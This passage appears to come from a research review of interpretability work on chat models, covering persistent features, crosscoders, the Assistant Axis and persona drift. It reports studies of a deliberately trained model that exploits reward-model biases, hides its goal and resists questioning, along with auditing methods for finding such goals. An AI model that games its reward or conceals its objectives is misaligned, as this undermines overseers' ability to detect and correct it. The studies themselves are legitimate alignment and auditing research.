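None of the six classes relates to being the Assistant, refusing requests or telling the truth. This is very weak evidence about chat models, because Gemma 2 2B is a small base model and so has no default Assistant to represent.

Another problem is that Sun and colleagues measured firing frequencies on general text, where conversations in the chat format are rare. If 1% of the tokens came from such conversations, a latent active on all of those tokens and no others would have a frequency of 1%, a tenth of the cutoff for dense latents. The feature that Lindsey and colleagues found active on all 100 prompts in the chat format would be easy to miss in such a sample.

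The classes also depend on which tests the researchers wrote, and none looked for honesty or refusal. The unexplained latents could include safety-relevant ones, and a component that never varies could be in the autoencoder's bias.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) provides somewhat better evidence because it covers a model that has an Assistant. Its preliminary study looked at the ten densest features of the 30-million-feature transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku and found plausible interpretations for six. Most of these six were low-level features for things like content words, line breaks, commas and places where a sentence might end. The researchers were surprised that features this dense remained, since a dictionary of that size has room to split them into rarer ones. They take this as a sign that the other four may also be meaningful.

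These features did not form antipodal pairs. The two features most opposed in meaning, one for tokens unlikely to end a sentence and the other for possible endings, had a cosine similarity of −0.14. A transcoder represents steps of computation, and two steps can respond to opposite conditions without having opposite effects.

So even in a deployed assistant, the most frequently active features that anyone has interpreted concern syntax and tokenization. But ten features is a small sample, and a transcoder covers only what MLPs compute, so it may miss information about the Assistant that attention copies between tokens.

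### Latents specific to the chat model

Another approach is to look for what post-training added. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B with a crosscoder. This is a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of both models on the same text and rebuilds both. Each latent has one strength $f_j$, shared by the two models, and a separate direction for each:

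$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

If the base model has no use for a latent, its base direction should shrink toward zero. Minder and colleagues therefore compared the lengths of the two directions:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

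A latent scores 0.5 if both models use it equally and 1 if only the chat model uses it. Latents scoring above 0.9 were counted as chat-only.

With the usual L1 penalty, 3,176 of the 73,728 latents qualified as chat-only, but most were spurious. The penalty applies to the length of each direction, so it can push the base direction to zero even when the concept is present in the base model. Minder and colleagues checked for this by comparing how much each latent helped to explain the base model's activations and the chat model's. About 67% of the supposedly chat-only latents failed. They then trained a crosscoder without this penalty, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch. It had 134 chat-only latents, and only one failed.

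About 40% of the 134 are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that open and close each turn. The share varies a good deal among the latents that Minder and colleagues interpreted:

| What the latent responds to | Share of its activity on template tokens |
|---|---|
| The model has just refused | 96.6% |
| A request for detailed information | 93.3% |
| A joke | 68.3% |
| Harmful content in the user's message | 54.3% |
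| Sensitive content in general | 48.0% |
| Stereotypes about a group | 32.3% |
| Personal questions, especially about the model | 27.5% |
| A request for harmful instructions | 27.0% |
| A false statement by the user | 16.0% |

All of the latents in this table are triggered features, and a high share does not make one dialogue-wide. The latent at the top, for example, is active on template tokens only after a refusal. The model seems to use these tokens to store conclusions about the conversation so far. Other latents respond to a broader range of content. The one for sensitive content was active on all four test messages. Three of them asked how to build a bomb, why men are so evil and whether sex should hurt, and the fourth expressed dislike of French people. The latent for stereotypes responded only to the messages about men and about the French. The one for personal questions reached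 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?", so it is partly active on questions that aren't about the model.

The template tokens affect behavior. Minder and colleagues fed the base model's activations into the upper layers of the chat model, except on template tokens, where they used the chat model's own. Early in the response, this brought the output at least as close to the chat model's as adding about 1,600 of the most chat-specific latents, which had closed half of the gap. A few tokens per turn can therefore carry much of what distinguishes a chat model, but a feature active only on those tokens would look rare if its frequency were averaged over all tokens.

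Chat-only latents also fire more often than shared ones, but the crosscoder may cause this rather than post-training. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that features exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones in models similar to a smaller Claude 3 Sonnet. They suggest that because a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error in both models, an exclusive feature has to fire more often to be worth including when dictionary space is short. Simulated data supported this explanation, as exclusive features fired more often than shared ones when the dictionary had 1,024 places for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 places for 450.

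They then designated about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features as shared and gave them a weaker sparsity penalty so that they could absorb what the models had in common. The exclusive features became sparser, and most of them now had a clear meaning related to tool use or chatbot behavior. Much of the original density therefore came from competition for space in the dictionary.

Crosscoders could still miss persistent features. Each model has its own bias, so the two biases can represent a difference between the models that is the same on every token, without any latent. Minder and colleagues also point out that their method can't distinguish a new latent from an old one that now activates on different inputs. A feature that is triggered in the base model and dialogue-wide in the chat model would be an example of the latter. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that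 the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much information about the chat model's behavior as the part it reconstructed.

### Dictionaries for whole turns and chosen tokens

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a method better suited than an ordinary SAE to finding features that last. The method averages the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn and trains an SAE on the averages. A feature with a strength of 5 on a single token of a 200-token turn adds only 0.025 to the average, while one that stays at 2 throughout adds 2. The researchers trained such an SAE on conversations with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba. In one conversation, the Assistant gives 95 instead of 88 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. An ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, whereas the turn-averaged SAE had a feature for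 incorrect answers to number puzzles.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), the full paper, uses examples hand-picked to illustrate the contrast. In a broader comparison, a language model judge preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded only 74% of the time with turn-averaged features, compared with 95% with ordinary ones. Averaging also does nothing to keep constant components out of the bias.

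*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the Assistant and other personas in a Gemma model, measures frequency at particular tokens instead. It defines a feature's density as the percentage of samples in which the feature is active at a given position. The positions are the five tokens between the user's turn and the model's reply, the word "you" in the user's message, and the word "I" in the reply. This avoids the problem of a feature that is active in every conversation but on very few tokens. The figures for the five boundary tokens are easy to compare because each token occurs once per sample. The figures for "you" and "I" are harder to compare because a feature counts as active if it fires on any occurrence, and a long first-person reply gives it many more chances to fire than a short one.

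## Features that every Assistant dialogue switches on

Lindsey and colleagues found the clearest measured case of a dialogue-wide, safety-relevant feature in a model with a hidden goal, which Anthropic researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Lindsey and colleagues also describe features for being unable to answer a question. The chat format seems to push these features toward activation in every conversation, but they stay off in many.

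### A model with a hidden goal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate model called a reward model scores each response, and training pushes the language model toward high scores. If the reward model has a bias, the language model can learn to exploit it.

For a 2025 study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others deliberately trained a model to have a hidden objective. They fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku on fictional documents about an Oxford University study that found odd biases in reward models. According to the documents, reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, poems followed by a rhyme about the poem, and answers on legal topics that tell the user to call 911. This stage imitated pretraining, so none of the documents were in the chat format. The researchers then trained the model to act on most of the biases in conversations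 and held back a few as a test. They also penalized any mention of the biases, and the model learned not to reveal them when asked.

As this training went on, the model also acted more often on the held-back biases. For example, it added rhymes about its own poems more often, even though nobody had trained it to. This suggests that it had learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models instead of separate habits.

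### Active in 100 of 100 dialogues

Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model, using text that included the fictional documents but no conversations. In text of that kind, one feature was active almost only on passages that mentioned the Oxford study or its biases, so its label is unusually reliable.

This feature was active on all 100 short prompts in the chat format. Without the format, only one of them activated it, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, which is related to one of the biases.

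Lindsey and colleagues identified five more features that seemed related. These promoted words tied to particular biases, such as encouragement to vote or to use safe drinking water. The texts that activated them most included some mentions of the biases, and they received strong input from the main feature. They were harder to interpret than the main feature, and their activity on the same prompts varied more:

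| Feature | Active with the chat format | Active without it | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model biases (main feature) | 100% | 1% | 99 |
| Related feature A | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Related feature B | 19% | 1% | 18 |
| Related feature C | 68% | 0% | 68 |
| Related feature D | 92% | 0% | 92 |
| Related feature E | 100% | 3% | 97 |

All six features depend on the chat format, but only four are active in nearly every dialogue. Feature B is active in only about one dialogue in five, so the format makes it more likely to activate but isn't enough on its own. These features are rarely active without the chat format, unlike the traces narrow fine-tuning can leave, which show up on text of any kind.

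A sample of 100 is large enough to support the main result. If the true rate for the main feature were below 97%, 100 out of 100 would occur less than 5% of the time. The sample doesn't show how long the activity lasts, because every prompt was short and ended where the Assistant's answer begins. The start of an answer is not typical of the rest. In Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found that swapping in the base model's activations disturbed the chat model's predictions more than three times as much over the first few tokens of a response as over the whole response. Lindsey and colleagues found the bias features active later in two answers, after a finished poem and after a list of law schools, but they chose those points because the model was about to act on a bias there.

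### How a constant feature produces an occasional behavior

The main bias feature is always active at the start, but the model does not add a rhyme or a reminder to call 911 to every answer. Circuit tracing suggests that this is because the additions also depend on features activated by the content of the conversation. In one example, a user asks for a one-line poem, and the model writes it and then starts a second rhyme with the words "And now". The human and Assistant markers activate features for dialogue and AI, which supply most of the input to the bias features, while the poem activates poetry features. Together, the bias and poetry features activate features for adding a note to a text that seems finished, and some of these promote the word "And".

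The law school example works the same way, with law features in place of poetry features. The law and bias features together promote phrases such as "by the way" and activate features for contacting the authorities and encouraging people to vote.

A simple threshold could produce this pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for adding a closing rhyme becomes active when its total input exceeds 5. The bias features contribute 4 in every conversation, and the poetry features contribute 3 when there is a poem. In a conversation about taxes, the total is 4, so the feature stays inactive. After a poem, the total is 7, so the model adds the rhyme. Without the bias features, the total after a poem would be only 3, and the feature would stay inactive.

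To test the circuit, Lindsey and colleagues set the bias features to −10 times their original values. The probability of a rhyme about the poem fell from about 48% to 12%. The probability of the marker for the human's turn rose from 23% to 73%, making it the most likely next token, so the model would usually have stopped after the poem. In the law school example, they sampled 50 continuations with and without suppression. Suppression reduced the share that mentioned calling 911 from 42% to 6% and the share that encouraged voting from 56% to zero. Training had directly rewarded the encouragement to vote but not the advice about 911, so the same features contribute to both trained and untrained biases.

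The chocolate bias shows that a constantly active feature may contribute little to an answer, even when the answer matches the bias. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model gave "Chocolate" a probability of 49%. The bias features promoted that answer only weakly, both directly and through features for baking ingredients. Most of the contribution came from features that are active in recipes without chocolate, such as one group for herbs and aromatics, which had direct positive connections to the word "Chocolate". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that training had "hardwired" chocolate into the model's handling of recipes, in addition to strengthening the general circuit.

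Even so, suppressing the bias features changed the model's most likely answer from chocolate to vegetables. A weak pathway may have had such a large effect partly because the intervention was strong. Setting a feature to −10 times its original value changes it 11 times as much as switching it off would. If a feature adds 0.2 to the log-odds of "Chocolate", switching it off divides the odds by about 1.2, while setting it to −10 times its original value divides them by about 9.

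The same arithmetic applies to the poem. If the effect on the log-odds were proportional to the change in the features, merely switching them off would have reduced the rhyme from 48% to about 44%, not 12%. The real effect is probably larger, because features further along the circuit cannot fall below zero, so much of the extra push may do nothing. But the published figures do not show how much of the behavior depends on the features at their normal strength.

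### "Can't answer" as a default

A feature can receive input from the chat format in every conversation without always being active. Lindsey and colleagues found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has no hidden goal, while studying why the model sometimes makes things up.

Michael Batkin is an invented person. Given an unfinished sentence about which sport he plays, without the chat format, the model completed it with "Pickleball", a reasonable guess for a text predictor. When asked the same question in the chat format, it apologized and wrote that it could find no record of such a sports figure.

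The apology came from a group of "can't answer" features. In other texts, these are active when the Assistant questions the premise of a request or says it lacks information. Features that are active in conversations in general directly activate them. A group of features for unfamiliar names also activates them, and these seem to be on by default too, since a generic feature for first names helps to activate them.

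When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, his name activates features specific to him, which activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. All of these inhibit the "can't answer" features, which were at 10% or less of their level on the Batkin question. The model then answers "Basketball" with 99.9% probability.

The logic fits in one line. Let $b$ be the input from the chat format, $u$ the input from unfamiliar names, and $k$ the inhibition from known answers. The activity of the "can't answer" features is then roughly

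$$c = \max(0,\; b + u - k)$$

Suppose the chat format adds $b = 3$ to the "can't answer" features in every conversation. For Batkin, an unfamiliar name, $u$ might add 4 and $k$ subtract nothing, which gives 7. For Jordan, a familiar one, $u$ might add nothing and $k$ subtract 5, which gives zero because activity can't be negative. If 95 of 100 questions are about familiar things, the features will be active on only five. A researcher who counted how often they fire would classify them as triggered by unfamiliar names and miss that the chat format pushes toward "can't answer" every time. Measuring that push requires looking at the connections between features as well as their activity.

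The model can hallucinate when this inhibition misfires. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though less so than for Jordan, apparently because Karpathy's name was familiar even if his papers were not. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of Lindsey's coauthors, the model replied that it didn't know. Amplifying the "known answer" features made it invent a book called "The Batson Principle".

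Other interventions mostly supported the circuit. On the Batkin question, amplifying the "known answer" features cut the probability of starting an apology from 99.7% to 9%, and the most likely answer became "Chess". But amplifying the unfamiliar-name features twentyfold did not make the model refuse the Jordan question, although the circuit suggests that it should. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. They inferred the default from a few traced prompts, not from a count across 100 conversations like the one they did for the bias feature.

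Evidence from other models points to the opposite default. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their questions included ones with no definite answer and ones whose supporting text lacked the necessary information. Just before each answer, they measured the margin

$$\Delta(x) = z_{c^*}(x) - z_{a^*}(x)$$

where $z_{a^*}$ is the highest score of any token that begins an expression such as "I don't know", and $z_{c^*}$ is the highest score of any other token. A positive margin means that the model is about to answer. This was the case for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

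Nguyen and colleagues then added up how much each part of the model pushed the margin toward answering or declining. Even on questions that the models correctly declined, the running total favored answering through about the first 80% of the layers and only then turned toward declining. A tenfold amplification of the parts that promoted answering nearly eliminated wrongly declined questions, but with a thousandfold amplification of the parts that promoted declining, the models still answered many unanswerable questions. Answering therefore looks like the default in these models, with declining a late and often insufficient correction.

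Part of the disagreement may come from the measurement. The running total counts only what each part contributes directly to the final scores, so a "can't answer" feature in the middle layers that acts through later layers would show up late, even if it had been active from the start. This can't be the whole explanation, because a separate test that switched parts of the running model on and off also found that the parts that promote declining are in later layers. The models and questions also differ. A small open model may not have learned the same default as Claude 3.5 Haiku, and an unanswerable question may not be handled like one about an unfamiliar name. The "can't answer" default is best treated as a finding about one model, and perhaps about one kind of question.

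### How far the hidden-goal result extends

The bias feature also comes from a single model, and that model's training made it especially useful to link the biases to the Assistant in every dialogue. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reused the fictional documents, which describe 52 biases. Some apply to any answer that contains a number or mentions an animal, and others to answers in a particular language or with Python code. Nearly every conversation offers a chance to exploit at least one. Lindsey and colleagues therefore suggest that tying the biases to the Assistant may have been the simplest solution training could find. A goal that mattered only in conversations about virology would be less likely to become active in every dialogue. Honesty is relevant to almost every answer, so it might be more like the biases, but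 this experiment did not test it.

It is also unclear whether training on the goal created the link. To find out, researchers could run the same 100 prompts through the original Claude 3.5 Haiku, the version trained only on the documents, and the final model. Lindsey and colleagues compared texts with and without the chat format in the final model, but they report no such test on the earlier versions. They think the link most likely formed while the Assistant was being trained to get high scores from reward models. But the documents describe how reward models shape the behavior of AI systems, so reading them could have tied the biases to the Assistant before any training on conversations. In that case, the feature would reflect what the model had read about assistants like itself, and its constant activity would be weaker evidence of a goal.

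A forum post, *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, compares training stages using Sheshadri and colleagues' replication. It measures how much more active four sparse autoencoder features are on responses that conceal the goal than on responses that confess it. For all four, this difference increased during the final stage, which trained the model to resist questioning. However, the measurements come from responses without their prompts, and the post compares two kinds of response rather than unrelated conversations, so it doesn't show at which training stage a feature becomes active in every Assistant dialogue.

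The dictionary is a further complication because it was trained without conversations. This has an advantage, because the label "reward-model biases" comes from documents that discuss them and the dictionary could not have learned a separate meaning from chats. But the dictionary also has few features for things that occur mainly in chats. Lindsey and colleagues report that dictionaries trained this way had very few features for refusal. If fine-tuning had created a new direction for the Assistant's turn that partly overlapped with the one for biases, the bias feature could have been active in every conversation because of that overlap. The suppression tests are the best evidence against this, because they reduced the specific behaviors that the documents describe.

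### Auditing by the dialogue format

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that inspecting the features and circuits tied to the chat format could be a promising way to audit "models' most strongly ingrained characteristics". This way, an auditor would not need to guess the hidden goal. Someone searching for deception or power-seeking would probably have missed the model's tendency to put chocolate in soup, but might have found the bias feature in a list of features active in every conversation.

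They do not lay out a full procedure, but their test implies one. An auditor would run many short texts through the model with and without the chat format. For each feature $j$, the auditor would compute the difference between the shares of texts on which it is active:

$$D_j = C_j^{\text{chat}} - C_j^{\text{plain}}$$

The next steps would be to label the features with the largest differences and steer the suspicious ones. A cutoff of 0.9 would catch four of the six bias features and miss the two active in 19% and 68% of dialogues. The list would also contain many harmless features, such as those for dialogue in general or the start of an answer. Comparing it with a list from a model known to lack the suspected goal would remove many of these, which is another reason to test a control.

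Ranking features by activity would also miss the "can't answer" features, because other features keep them off on familiar topics. To find them, an auditor would have to list every feature that receives input from the dialogue features, whether or not it becomes active. But that list would be longer and would include features that also need a particular kind of content to become active, such as those for harmful requests. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that their methods could easily miss the relevant computation, so finding nothing would be only slight evidence that a model is safe.

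Sheshadri and colleagues later tried a simpler version of the audit on their replication, which they built from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained it on the fictional documents, then on pairs of responses in which the preferred one exploited more biases, and finally to hide its goal under persistent questioning. Afterward, automated questioning almost never got it to reveal the goal. Using a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama model, they added up each feature's activity on the Assistant token across the training prompts and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One of these was active in conversations when the model exploited a bias, for example by adding a needless decimal point or recommending a movie, and also on the documents that describe the biases.

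This result is encouraging because the sparse autoencoder had never been trained on the altered model or the fictional documents, but it does not reproduce the 100-out-of-100 result. Sheshadri and colleagues ranked features by total activity, which a few very strong activations can raise as much as many moderate ones, and they did not test the same prompts without the chat format. Within conversations, the feature activated when a bias appeared in the text, so it looks more like a triggered feature than a constant one. In the original Llama model, it was active mainly on chemistry and other technical content, and also on text about machine learning, so an auditor who labeled it from those texts might have overlooked it. Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the goal when they looked, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

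The Llama model may also have a weaker version of the goal. One test measured how much more the model acted on a new reward-model bias described in the prompt than on the same preference attributed to someone else. During training, this gap grew by 11 percentage points in the Claude model but only slightly in the Llama model. If the Llama model learned more of its biases as separate habits, a feature that stays active throughout would be less useful to it.

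OpenAI has proposed a related audit based on features for misaligned personas. These features can distinguish models that have become misaligned from those that have not, and OpenAI suggests using them as an early warning during training. This audit measures how strongly a model represents a known kind of bad behavior, while listing every feature tied to the chat format could, in principle, reveal a trait that nobody had thought to look for.

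## Whether the Assistant character stays active through a conversation

The test of the reward-model-bias feature stopped at the start of the first answer. Two studies from 2026 followed activations for longer. Lu and colleagues measured how close three open models stay to their default Assistant character over many turns. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for an emotional state that lasts from token to token in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither found a signal that stays steady regardless of the conversation's topic.

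### Building the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues wanted a scale that runs from the default Assistant to the other characters a model can play. With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, they drew up 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each (text placed before the conversation to tell the model how to behave). They also wrote 240 questions whose answers should depend on who is speaking, such as how one views people who take credit for others' work. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered every question under all five prompts, giving 1,200 responses per role. For comparison, each model also gave 1,200 responses to the same questions as itself, with a neutral prompt such as "Respond as yourself" or with none.

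Lu and colleagues used another language model to classify each response as full role-play, partial role-play that still claimed to be an AI, or no role-play. They then averaged the middle-layer activations over all response tokens, separately for full and partial role-play. This gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

Principal component analysis finds the directions, called components, along which a set of vectors varies most. The first component was almost the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. To locate the default Assistant, Lu and colleagues rescaled each component so that the two most extreme roles sat at 0 and 1. The Assistant was only 0.03 from the nearer end on the first component but 0.27 to 0.50 from it on the rest of the top ten, so it was extreme only on the first.

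The Assistant Axis itself is a difference of means. If $\bar h_{\text{default}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself, and $\bar h_r$ is the average for fully played role $r$ out of $R$, then

$$a = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_r$$

At the middle layer, this vector had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in every model. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of means for other models because the first component may not always separate the Assistant from other characters.

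Because the axis is a difference of means, it leaves out everything the Assistant has in common with the characters the model plays. It also has no natural point at which the Assistant switches off. A projection onto the axis can therefore show that the model is less Assistant-like than usual, but not that the Assistant is absent.

Lu and colleagues also measured how much persona matters in ordinary use. Across 18,777 Assistant responses from a public collection of chats, the components of persona space explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest mostly reflects the content and syntax of the responses. These percentages cover the whole persona space, not only the axis. Because they measure variation, they show that persona-related activity shifts a good deal between ordinary chats, but not how much of an activation constantly represents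 the Assistant character.

### The axis in base models

A base model has no default Assistant character, but it may already have the scale on which post-training places that character. Lu and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they had the base version of Gemma 2 27B read the chat version's responses and repeated the analysis on the base version's activations. The main components were nearly identical to the chat version's. This shows that the base model distinguishes the characters in much the same way when it reads them, but not whether it would produce them unprompted, because the chat version wrote the text.

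In a second, causal test, Lu and colleagues used the axis from chat models to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as they continued openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". Steering toward the Assistant end produced text with more speakers who were therapists or consultants and fewer with a spiritual or religious purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mostly comes from helpful human characters in the pretraining text, and that post-training adds further associations, such as being an AI.

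This matters for persistence because it places the Assistant on a scale that the model also uses for other characters, such as therapists, pirates and ghosts. Post-training moves the model's usual position to one end of that scale, but this doesn't imply that anything keeps it there.

### Drift over fifteen turns

To see whether the position holds through a conversation, Lu and colleagues had three frontier models, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, play the user in long conversations. The four domains were coding help, writing help, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. For each domain they invented five users with 20 topics each, which gave 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. The model under study had no system prompt, and nobody tried to jailbreak it.

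In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed in the normal Assistant range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved much further from the Assistant end of the axis. All three models did this with all three simulated users. The models also gave more harmful answers when they were further from the Assistant end, though some characters far from it were harmless.

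So a strongly Assistant-like position is common in dialogue, but it isn't dialogue-wide in the sense that the bias feature was.

Fifteen turns is short for current coding agents. *ContextEcho* (2026) examines persona drift in long sessions of agentic coding, in which a model works through a task in many small steps. It tests four Anthropic models at 12 points in one 9,643-step session. Some of them drifted substantially, mostly in their tone and how they described themselves. A wider comparison of 23 models from 10 organizations found drift in several model families, though the amount varied widely. Compaction, which replaces old parts of a session with a shorter version, did not reliably undo the drift.

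*ContextEcho* measures behavior, so it doesn't show that the models moved along the Assistant Axis. A model could become terse after thousands of tool calls without becoming more like another character, such as a ghost or a bard. But the results suggest that coding conversations may be stable only when they are short.

### Recomputation or inertia

Drift could be explained by inertia or by recomputation. With inertia, each turn starts from where the last one ended, so the conversation gradually shifts the model's position. With recomputation, the model computes its position from scratch on each turn using the text in its context, and it only seems to drift because that text changes.

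Lu and colleagues tested this by converting 15,000 user messages into embeddings, vectors that summarize each message's meaning, and fitting a linear regression from the embedding to the position of the model's next response. The latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position. Positions tended to be high after requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits, and low after emotional disclosures, requests for a particular literary voice, and demands that the model reflect on its own processes or describe what its existence feels like. However, the embeddings explained only about 10% of the variance in how much the position had changed since the previous response. Lu and colleagues infer that the position depends mostly on the latest message and less on the previous position.

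At first sight, the 10% seems to tell against recomputation, because a message that determines the new position ought to predict the change as well. A simple model shows why it need not. Suppose that the position after message $u_n$ is

$$p_n = f(u_n) + e_n$$

where $e_n$ is everything the message doesn't explain. The change since the previous turn is then

$$p_n - p_{n-1} = f(u_n) - f(u_{n-1}) + e_n - e_{n-1}$$

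The latest message directly supplies only the first of these four terms. If successive messages were unrelated, the latest message would explain about 27% to 39% of the change, half the share of the position that it explains. But successive messages in a conversation tend to be similar, which means that much of $f(u_n)$ and $f(u_{n-1})$ cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two, a message that explains 65% of the position will explain only about 12% of the change. The observed 10% is therefore roughly what we would expect from recomputation.

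However, inertia could produce similar numbers. A message about grief on turn ten usually follows nine other turns about grief, so it also carries information about the history. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that user messages depend on the conversation so far. A cleaner test would put the same message at the end of many different conversations and measure how much the position varies.

One of their case studies gives a rough idea of what such a test might find. The first message told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, which pushed its position far from the Assistant. A question about the broker's background moved it further away, while ordinary requests for explanations moved it back. After enough of these requests, the position was in the Assistant range again. The user then asked how to get a fake passport, and Qwen refused in half of the attempts, though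 it had complied with the earlier unethical requests every time. The return to the Assistant range suggests recomputation, but the earlier turns still had some influence, since the return took several requests and Qwen still complied half of the time.

A pilot experiment in *Many Are My Names* also suggests this. It tracks features that are active when a model speaks from inside a character, which the paper calls Immersive Simulation Mode, and mostly inactive when it speaks as the Assistant. Another model played the user in ten-turn conversations, 12 emotional and 12 neutral. In the neutral ones, the features stayed near zero in both Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the emotional ones, Gemma's feature was strongly active from the first turn. Llama's started at zero, reached its usual role-play level by the fourth turn and stayed there.

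Gemma's fast start is partly because the researchers picked prompts that had already set off the effect in Gemma. Llama's rise is more informative. The simulated user had instructions to keep the same emotional frame throughout, so the latest message probably doesn't explain all of the rise. But the messages may have become more intense, and Llama's input also came to include its own replies.

In a transformer, inertia could only come from that text. The residual stream at a new token starts from that token alone, and any information about earlier turns has to arrive through attention. Apparent inertia is therefore also recomputed, but from the whole transcript instead of just the last message.

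### What an average over a turn hides

Lu and colleagues average the projection over each turn, which can hide changes within a response. A 200-token response with a projection of 3 on every token has the same average as one with a projection of 6 on the first 100 tokens and 0 on the rest, though in the second the model stopped being Assistant-like halfway through. They also average over up to 100 conversations, which can hide sudden changes between turns. If the projection dropped abruptly in each conversation but at different turns, the averaged curve would still slope gently. The averages exclude the user's turns and the markers between turns, so they can't show whether the model represents the Assistant while it is reading.

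*Many Are My Names* describes two immersion features in Gemma with very different patterns of activity within a turn. One is active on only 1% to 3% of tokens, mainly on a line break just before the reply. The other is active on 21% to 43% of tokens, over continuous stretches of a character's speech. Both were present in nearly all samples of most role-played characters, but the first would barely show up in an average over tokens.

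A single axis also can't show which parts of the Assistant remain when a model plays someone else. *Many Are My Names* compares 7,500 replies as the Assistant, 30,000 as one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and 5,000 requested stories. It identifies Assistant-trait features by steering, where amplifying one makes a character behave more like the Assistant, for example by repeatedly offering help. The table shows the share of samples in which each kind of feature was active. For trait features, the share is an average measured at selected tokens. For immersion features, a sample counts if the feature is active at any token.

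| Features | As the Assistant | In role-play | In a requested story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant traits, Gemma | 82% | 57% | 2% or less |
| Assistant traits and identity, Llama | 74% | 56% | 0.1% or less |
| Brief immersion feature, Gemma | 8% | 91–100% | 100% |
| Longer-lasting immersion feature, Gemma | 4% | 45–100% | 100% |
| Immersion feature, Llama | 0% | 99.8–100% | 100% |

Much of the Assistant seems to stay active when the model plays an assigned character, while almost none of it is active when the model writes a story about someone. Even a feature for Gemma's identity as a Google language model was active in 11% to 68% of samples, depending on the character. The clearest case is a feature for validating the user's emotions, which was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for each of the four characters, including the dog. The Assistant Axis subtracts the role-played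 characters from the Assistant, so it would remove most of a feature they share, such as this one. A model that has moved far along the axis may therefore have added a character without losing the Assistant.

However, the emotion-validating feature isn't necessarily always on. Nearly every user message in the data expressed an emotion for it to respond to. The study also can't show whether any always-on features exist, because its filters discarded features that were about equally active in all settings.

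### Emotion vectors follow the passage

Emotion is a natural candidate for a lasting internal state, since a person who has just received terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. If the model represented the Assistant as having such moods, some direction should stay active through tokens unrelated to the mood's cause.

Sofroniew and colleagues began with 171 emotion words, such as "calm", "desperate" and "brooding". For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion, without using the word. The researchers averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token on, since the emotion should be apparent by then, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations vary most in neutral dialogues. They call the results emotion vectors, without claiming that the model feels anything,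 and take them mostly from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

These vectors were local, meaning they tracked the emotion relevant to the current passage and the words about to follow. In one conversation, the "calm" vector is inactive on an excited user's message full of exclamation marks and becomes active on the Assistant's measured reply. In eight prompts where the user's tone should differ from the Assistant's, the values at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with those on the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The values on the colon predicted the reply's emotional tone better (a correlation of 0.87) than those at the end of the user's message (0.59).

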